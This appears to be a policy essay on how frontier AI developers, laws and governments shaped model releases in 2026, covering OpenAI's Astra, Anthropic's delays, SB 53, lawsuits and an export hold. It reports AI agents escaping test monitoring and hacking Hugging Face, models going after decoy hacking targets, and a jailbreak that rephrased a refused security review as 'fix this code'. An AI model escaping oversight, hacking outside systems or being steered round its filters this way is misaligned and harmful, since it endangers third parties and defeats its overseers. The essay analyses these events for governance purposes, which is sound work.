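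On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given any model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI feared that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test. In sessions with experts, it built an exploit for a well-defended browser that could run commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

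The zero-days are strong evidence, because Astra could not have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI applied its own threshold cautiously when it rated the model Critical, because the tests covered fewer targets than the "many" systems in the definition.

The company then had to show that its safeguards against both malicious users and the model itself were good enough for release. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt were independent (1 − 0.915^10). Classifiers also check what gets past the model's refusals, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The release decision therefore depends on how often an attacker defeats all the layers together, which the refusal rate alone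 doesn't measure.

To test the model's own behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and placed decoy targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but Astra's true rate may not be zero. If it made no attempts in 100 tests, for example, the true rate could still be about 3%.

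OpenAI decided that these safeguards were sufficient and announced that it would soon release Astra to the public with its strongest hacking functions restricted. It did not name a date. A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The safeguards might mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A ChatGPT user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop.

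Under this plan, Astra would be a public product for most purposes and a partner-only model for advanced hacking. A developer that can separate a model's abilities in this way does not have to choose one release option for the whole model, but this works only while the developer keeps the weights.

OpenAI's written rule affected this decision more than Anthropic's affected the decision about Mythos Preview. It gave OpenAI a definition to test against and required stronger safeguards before release. But OpenAI still decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient, and outsiders learned this from the same announcement that confirmed the danger.

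*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) suggested that the slowdown announced in August might be the first by a leading developer in response to its own model's abilities. That may be true of development, but Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public four months earlier because of similar abilities. Anthropic chose the narrower release even though, unlike OpenAI, it had no hacking threshold. OpenAI had more time to prepare its safeguards, so the comparison is not exact, but it is a reason to doubt that a written threshold makes a developer stricter.

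### Anthropic's three delays, November 2026

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced three separate decisions to hold something back:

| Decision | What it restricts | Reason given | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release paused | Public access to new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment delayed | Staff use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | After that work |
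| Pretraining postponed | Training of the next model | Better security for the weights and better alignment | January at the earliest, at least six weeks late |

Some reporters combined the pretraining pause with the release delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was delaying its latest model's public release by six weeks. But in the statements Johnson quotes, Amodei does not apply that figure to the release. The passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) makes clear that the six weeks apply to pretraining. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the postponed training separately from the paused launches.

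Anthropic could launch the model before January if it fixed the classifiers quickly, or much later if it did not, so a customer who read about a six-week delay would be misled into expecting a January launch. Postponing pretraining delays every release option for a future model, including internal use, but has no direct effect on existing models.

The pause barred offering the finished models as public products but still allowed internal use and partner access. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one model, which was stricter than its treatment of Mythos Preview, which staff were using widely after a one-day review.

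The pause was based on Anthropic's finding that its classifiers, one of its safeguards, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In its policy, Anthropic firmly promises only to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, from 2025. The policy also recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Weak classifiers would make that argument difficult, so the pause is consistent with that recommendation, although the firm promise did not require Anthropic to exceed the 2025 level.

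The policy also did not require the company to postpone pretraining, because its promises to delay apply only around the automated-research threshold and depend on what rivals are doing. Amodei described a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. He said no incident had prompted Anthropic's actions, which he presented as voluntary first steps towards the law he wants Congress to pass. He still considered stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

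According to the essay, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research on making future models more capable. Lotz reports that the company is treating this as an experiment.

Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public statement. Outsiders cannot tell when pretraining would otherwise have begun, but Johnson reports that METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have evaluators embedded at Anthropic, who may be able to check.

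### Changing a release compared with preventing one

The cases offer weaker support than they first appear to for the claim that norms more often change the form or date of a release than prevent it.

| Case | Change of form | Change of date | Public release prevented? | Did a written rule require the restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Classifiers and tighter security | None announced | No | Yes |
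| Mythos Preview | Partners only | None announced | Yes, at the April announcement | No |
| Astra | Hacking functions restricted | Weeks of delay | No | Yes, though OpenAI judged what was enough |
| November delays | Limited internal use of one model | Launches and training postponed | Only for now | No |

A written rule required the restrictions on Opus 4 and Astra, and in both cases the company still chose a public product. Anthropic's policy would have let it sell the one model it refused to offer to the public at all. The conclusion therefore rests on two cases as a claim about written norms. It has slightly more support as a claim about cautious developers in general, but the November pause was only days old in early December 2026 and, with no end date, could become a cancellation.

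The conclusion also leaves out open weights. The rules for Opus 4 and Astra didn't allow publishing the weights, but hardly anyone noticed because neither company was likely to publish them. The same rules would have prevented a release by a developer whose whole strategy is to give its models away.

Even where a rule required a restriction, the company might have imposed it anyway. Anthropic was building classifiers before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them. OpenAI had just suffered a break-in by its own agents, so it had good reason to be careful with a model that was better at hacking. Mythos Preview shows that a company can severely restrict a model without a rule requiring it, which makes it harder to credit the rules for the restrictions in the other cases.

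The way these cases became public biases the sample too. Both companies had published frameworks and chose to announce what they were doing. Other companies, as Shevlane found, have held models back without telling anyone. A developer that drops a project early because it would break a norm has even less reason to announce it. Such decisions are the clearest examples of prevention, so a sample of announced cases probably contains too few of them. It also contains too few releases that a norm did not change. Sonnet 4, which passed its rule-out test and was released with the usual protections, is easy to study only because it shared a system card with Opus 4. The sample also leaves out cases in which a government stepped in, such as the holds on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6.

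These four cases show that a norm can change a release without stopping it, but not how often this happens. Estimating that would require a list of every model that came near a threshold, including those that developers abandoned, and outsiders have no such list. Embedded evaluators might be able to start one if their agreements let them publish it.

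## What happens to a developer that breaks a norm

If OpenAI had released Astra to the public in August 2026, before it had suitable safeguards, the company would have broken its own Preparedness Framework. California's Attorney General might then have sought a fine or a court order. Staff might have resigned, and job candidates and customers might have gone to a competitor. Whether these threats would deter a company depends on how severe each one is and how likely someone is to carry it out.

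### Laws in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a third in Illinois. The EU's AI Act covers more companies and allows much larger fines. The New York column below uses the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025, and the EU column uses the Act's original timetable.

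| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful |
| What must they do before release? | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Publish a safety framework | Assess and reduce serious risks; companies that signed the Code of Practice also send the AI Office a report |
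| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| When does it apply? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

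For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that counts as large. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators cut that maximum from $10 million late in the bill's passage. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, while SB 53 provides only a fine when a company breaks its safety framework.

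California's *SB 53* (2025) treats the four release options differently. It defines deploying a model as letting someone outside the company use, modify or copy it. This covers public products, open weights and partner access, except when the partner's main purpose is to help develop or evaluate the model. Before or when it deploys a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Developers can do this in a system card, so the law makes part of an industry custom compulsory.

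Internal use does not count as deployment, but a large developer must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries.

The Act has a large gap in its coverage of internal accidents. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The 10^26 compute threshold narrows the law further, because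 efficient models can stay below it.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

### How SB 53 makes a company's own rules enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before it deploys a model. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. If it then breaks its own rules, only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, which a court sets according to how severe the violation was.

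The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, says that OpenAI has already broken the law in this way. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the allegation. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53, in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three in four areas: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and Astra in September, without publishing any of these ratings.

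OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the law. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those tests cannot replace the missing rating. If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted each release as one violation, the fines could reach $3 million.

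The obvious objection to SB 53 is that it rewards vague promises. A company that promises to publish a risk rating before every release breaks the law if it releases a model without one. A competitor that promises to "consider appropriate assessments" can also release a model without a rating and say that it considered the matter. A lawyer would therefore recommend the competitor's wording to other companies.

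An earlier dispute supports this objection. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with high hacking ability, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the accusation misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI was therefore defending itself partly by pointing to unclear wording that it had written.

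SB 53 limits vagueness to some extent. A company has to address ten topics, and it must summarise its assessments with each release, so readers can judge how substantial they are. But the Act sets no minimum level of safety that a framework must reach. Stelling and colleagues' low scores for existing frameworks show how much room this leaves for weak ones.

The Act may not cover every safety commitment that Anthropic publishes. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic sold a model without the weapons classifiers that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires, the Attorney General could seek a fine, provided that the compliance framework contained the same promise. Otherwise, the state would have to argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is also a "frontier AI framework".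 That is plausible because the Act's definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, but Anthropic could answer that it had published a different document for this purpose.

Companies have a decent reason to keep two documents. A company that could be fined for missing any goal would set itself easier goals, while a voluntary policy lets it aim higher. The drawback is that the public may think the better-known voluntary policy is the binding one.

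SB 53 would still partly cover a promise that Anthropic moved to its voluntary policy, because the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If Anthropic secretly switched off its classifiers while still advertising them, it could be fined for the false statement alone. However, the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that sincerely makes a promise and abandons it a year later has not necessarily made a false statement.

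### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its caption does not cite SB 53, although only Bonta's office can collect fines under that act.

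The deception claim is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its public assurances. According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly told people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure, isolated environments. Yet it allegedly tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, and for several weeks missed signs that agents had escaped. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show that such assurances were likely to mislead the public, but not that any particular customer believed them.

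Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports another alleged discrepancy. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The gap is worrying, but it does not by itself prove deception. That depends largely on how serious the undisclosed incidents were and whether OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete. Bonta says that the company refused to give investigators details about all the incidents.

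The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe at most $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents, but could owe $250 million if it counted 100,000 misled customers.

A court order could cost OpenAI more than either sum. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. An order to stop certain tests until monitoring improved, for example, could delay every model that needed those tests.

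OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Pusateri added that the company had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The point about other laboratories could help OpenAI argue that it behaved no worse than its peers, but it does not address the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's assurances about its own testing were misleading.

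No court has tested the allegations yet, and there was no news of a ruling by early December. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported that Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November.

Plaintiffs can use a company's warnings, as well as its promises, against it. In November, four non-profit groups prepared a case under the same Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups argue that the companies know they cannot reliably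 control their systems and continue anyway.

Unlike Bonta, these groups are private plaintiffs, so they must have lost money or property to sue under this law. If their argument succeeded, developers that speak openly about danger would give opponents more evidence than developers that stay quiet. SB 53 partly corrects this imbalance by requiring large developers to publish their risk assessments.

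### Industry custom as evidence of negligence

Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, includes claims beyond deception. PPC Land (2026) reports ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant owed people reasonable care, failed to take it and harmed them as a result. Courts consider industry customs when deciding what reasonable care was. If nearly every developer puts classifiers on models that can help make weapons, and one company releases such a model without them, its lawyers will have to explain why. The plaintiff can cite the custom even if the company never promised to follow it.

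A company can follow industry custom and still be held liable. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm, and neither had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend weak monitoring just by showing that its competitors' monitoring was also weak.

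A plaintiff may also treat a company's own promises as a measure of reasonable care. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for a pause on OpenAI's products in the state until the company takes the safety measures it has itself called necessary, including following its published safety framework and restoring its earlier commitment of 20% of its resources to alignment and safety research.

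Negligence law is poorly suited to enforcing many release norms because it applies only when someone has been harmed. If a developer skips its biology tests and nobody misuses the model, it has broken a norm without harming anyone. If someone does use the model to help start an epidemic, it could be very hard to prove that they would have failed without it, and the damage could far exceed what the developer can pay.

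### Claims by investors

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so investors can now sue if they lose money because the company made a materially false or misleading statement about safety. Suppose Anthropic told investors that it protected every model with classifiers after secretly removing them, and its shares fell by $10 when the news came out. Misled investors with 50 million shares could claim about $500 million, which is 500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

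Such claims depend heavily on the company's wording. American courts usually dismiss complaints about general optimism, such as "safety is at the heart of what we do", because reasonable investors do not rely on it. A specific false statement about which protections are in place carries much more legal risk. Securities law therefore gives executives another reason to be vague, but it also makes secret breaches far more expensive.

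Warnings in a company's filings can also protect it, because investors who lose money to a risk they were warned about can hardly claim to be surprised. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action", a risk that its dispute with the Pentagon had already illustrated.

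Investors might even object to too much caution. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if no other developer did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. About a month later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general releases and postponed training on its own. This would be a weak basis for a lawsuit, because openly changing a plan is not fraud. But it shows that securities law is limited as a sanction for unsafe releases, since it protects investors from being misled about danger or the cost of caution but does not require a company to be cautious.

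### Staff objections and the race to the top

Employees often learn of a breach before anyone outside does. SB 53 protects the employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe occurred. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Late changes to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

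So a staff complaint can lead to a legal penalty even when no outsider could have spotted the problem. Public warnings can also help prosecutors. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. Their warning makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody inside the company was worried, although they were not describing a broken release rule.

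Staff can also leave or refuse to join. Amodei bases an optimistic theory on this, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

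The mechanism needs no regulator, and it is plausible because a laboratory that keeps losing excellent researchers for the same reason has a strong incentive to remove that reason. But Amodei runs the company that benefits from this story, and he gives no figures or named examples. He hears mainly from people who accepted his offer, and they know which explanation their new chief executive wants to hear. Candidates who chose a competitor for its pay or faster releases do not report back to him.

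That 11 companies followed Anthropic's example and adopted safety frameworks fits his account and others equally well, because many of those companies had signed the Seoul commitments and some now face legal duties. It would be much better evidence if a competitor's recruiters testified that they had lost candidates over a missing safeguard and the company then adopted it.

Imitation can also weaken a norm. GovAI points out that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and worries that some will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Amodei acknowledges that the approach works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

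### Customers and the pull of performance benchmarks

Performance benchmarks push developers in the opposite direction. When a company launches a flagship model, people expect it to score higher than the previous one and to compete with its rivals' latest models. If it does not, journalists report that the company has fallen behind, and customers can switch within days. This expectation works like a norm, with lost sales as the penalty. It can make a safe but weaker model very hard to launch, even though no law or safety framework forbids it.

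Imagine two coding products. The first completes 80% of a customer's tasks. The second has stricter safeguards and completes 74%, partly because its filters sometimes interrupt legitimate work. For a customer with 1,000 tasks a month, the safer product leaves 60 more for staff to do. If each costs $50 in wages, choosing the safer product costs the customer $3,000 a month. Most of the benefit goes to other people, such as potential victims of cyberattacks, so a customer that compares only its own costs will choose the first product.

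The difference in performance is also easier to see than the difference in safety. Both companies can put their coding scores in a launch announcement, but there is no agreed measure of how much less likely the second product is to contribute to a catastrophe. Some buyers do care about safety that protects them. A bank might prefer the stricter product because an agent that ignored instructions could damage the bank's systems. That gives developers a reason to make agents obedient and reliable, but much less reason to prevent a stranger from using the model to make a toxin.

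Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and calls the Race to the Top a powerful way to counteract it. Anthropic's filing suggests how strong the commercial pressure is. Mowshowitz reads it as telling investors that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this will find it hard to hold back a more capable model for long, even if many recruits admire the decision.

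### How well companies kept their White House commitments

If damage to reputation and recruitment were a strong sanction, companies would mostly keep promises they could break without legal penalty. The best test is how leading AI companies have treated the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House, beginning in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed.

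The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a verbatim passage. For instance, a passage about "empowering trust and safety teams" became a question about whether the company did so. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024, using a language model to help find material. A company earned a point only if the documents showed that it had done what the passage described.

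| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of the 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest company, OpenAI | 83% |
| Lowest company, Apple | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

Companies scored especially poorly on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero on all three questions, which covered cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. Companies did better on the other commitments, and on six of the eight, at least one company earned every available point. The six highest-scoring companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, all scored at least 60% and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

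A developer whose weights are stolen can no longer control who uses the model, so the low score for security could be a concern. However, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies had promised to report publicly only on their models' abilities and risks, and they have good reasons to keep security details secret. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. Apple's low score partly reflects that it signed in July 2024, only five months before the cut-off.

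The average of 53% therefore measures how much compliance an outsider could confirm, and companies did not necessarily break the other 47% of their promises. Compliance that outsiders can't confirm is still a serious problem for a sanction that works through reputation, because customers and recruits cannot punish a breach they cannot see. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing looks the same to them as one that does not protect its weights at all.

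The scores may also overstate what the promises achieved. Companies would probably have tested their models and funded safety research without signing anything, and the study does not compare them with companies that did not sign. Comparing Forum members with non-members does not solve this, because the members were also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write and publish documents. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled them, and require companies to report what they changed as a result.

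The Midas Project's 2026 analysis is much narrower, covering only a few OpenAI releases. It is more useful for judging a release, because OpenAI had made a specific promise and anyone could check the system cards for the ratings. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments but apparently left out ratings that its own framework required. A good general record is weak evidence that a company will keep a particular promise when a new model is ready to launch.

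## Choosing where there is no agreed standard

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out its risk ratings because OpenAI had promised in writing to publish them. Four disputes from 2026 are harder to judge because the parties disagree about what the rule is or who may set it. Developers have to choose a release option before anyone settles these disputes.

### Government holds without a published test

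In June 2026 the US government restricted two American companies' newest models within two weeks.

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When did the restriction start? | 12 June, three days after launch | 26 June, with a limited preview |
| What did the government do? | Ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access | Asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of partners |
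| Which customers had access? | None, until some US organisations got Mythos 5 back from 26 June | About 20 companies, with government approval |
| What was the legal basis? | Export-control law | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| When did it end? | 30 June; Fable returned on 1 July | 9 July, with the public launch |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strict filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's filters. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor. The Commerce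 Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. The department had often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology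 that is essential to national security.

It is doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on Fable's answers, so access gives away part of the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework at least plausible because some answers, such as those that help an attacker, might be controlled technology. That argument supports a control on dangerous answers better than a ban on every foreign user.

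The jailbreak was simple. Anthropic had shown Amazon's paper to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but agreed to "fix this code". Amazon's researchers then took several manual steps to turn its fixes into scripts that tested whether the patches worked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Both may describe the same output, since a script that tests a patch may have to try the attack the patch should stop.

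Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This satisfied the government, although critics had said that no fix was possible because a model has to find a flaw in order to repair it. thezvi, in *AI #173*, had argued that Anthropic would have to stop blocking such requests or take away much of Fable's ability to code. Anthropic did neither, but the critics were right that a fix would make Fable less useful for coding. Anthropic concedes that the classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, and Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

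Rozenshtein, citing David Sacks, reports the government's case that a partner trusted by both sides had shown the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. Officials had some reason to be alarmed, because Anthropic itself had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards.

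However, the evidence about this particular jailbreak favours Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models including GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company ran these tests itself, but Moussouris also thought the paper should never have triggered an export control.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan relay a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for export controls before Fable's launch, after Anthropic gave more organisations access to its most capable model. One source in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) suggested that, if perfect resistance to jailbreaks was impossible, the solution might be an "attitude fix", but no developer can test a model against that criterion.

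Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the order but gave no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first such request before an American model's launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's own threshold did not require the limit. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit in two browsers, but did not build a complete attack on its own. The company agreed to the limited preview but objected that such a process should not become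 "the long-term default".

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light after further government testing. A White House official denied this and said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official may well be right about the law. But Commerce had just forced a competitor's product off the market, so OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

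The executive order behind this process, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), rules out mandatory licensing. Instead, developers can choose to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified process for measuring hacking ability.

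In August, companies at a White House meeting agreed to the resulting framework, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration would not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 13 October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable because developers could train on them and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most, but that doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. OpenAI, for example, publishes a definition of "Critical" hacking ability without publishing every task it uses to test for it. If only a few companies know a threshold, other developers cannot plan for it and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly.

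In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a more formal power to stop releases, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

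Anthropic's objection to the Fable order is therefore consistent with its support for regulation. Under Amodei's plan, an outside assessor would have examined the jailbreak before the government acted, and could have checked whether other models did the same thing. But the essay does not say how much risk is "unacceptable". Without a limit, officials could decide either way even after an assessor had confirmed every fact about Fable. A full assessment also takes time, so the law would need an emergency power for jailbreaks that criminals were already using, preferably one that expired unless an assessor confirmed the danger.

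Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could supply part of that missing limit. It asks four questions:

1. How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can someone find out about it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak in Fable would score low on the first question. It would also score fairly low on the third, because Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps. It would now score high on the last, because newspapers have printed the prompt. The scale doesn't yet include a rule for combining such different scores, or a total that would justify withdrawing a model.

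Until someone publishes a standard, a developer can reduce the chance of a sudden shutdown. Before launch, it can run competitors' public models on the tasks its filters are meant to block. Then, if someone reports a jailbreak, it can show within hours what the jailbreak adds beyond what those models already do. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and others. A developer can also prepare a response less drastic than withdrawal, such as sending all security questions to an older model. It can also schedule the government's 30 days before partners get access, so if partners are to start on 1 March 2027, officials should have the model by 30 January.

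### Limits on military use

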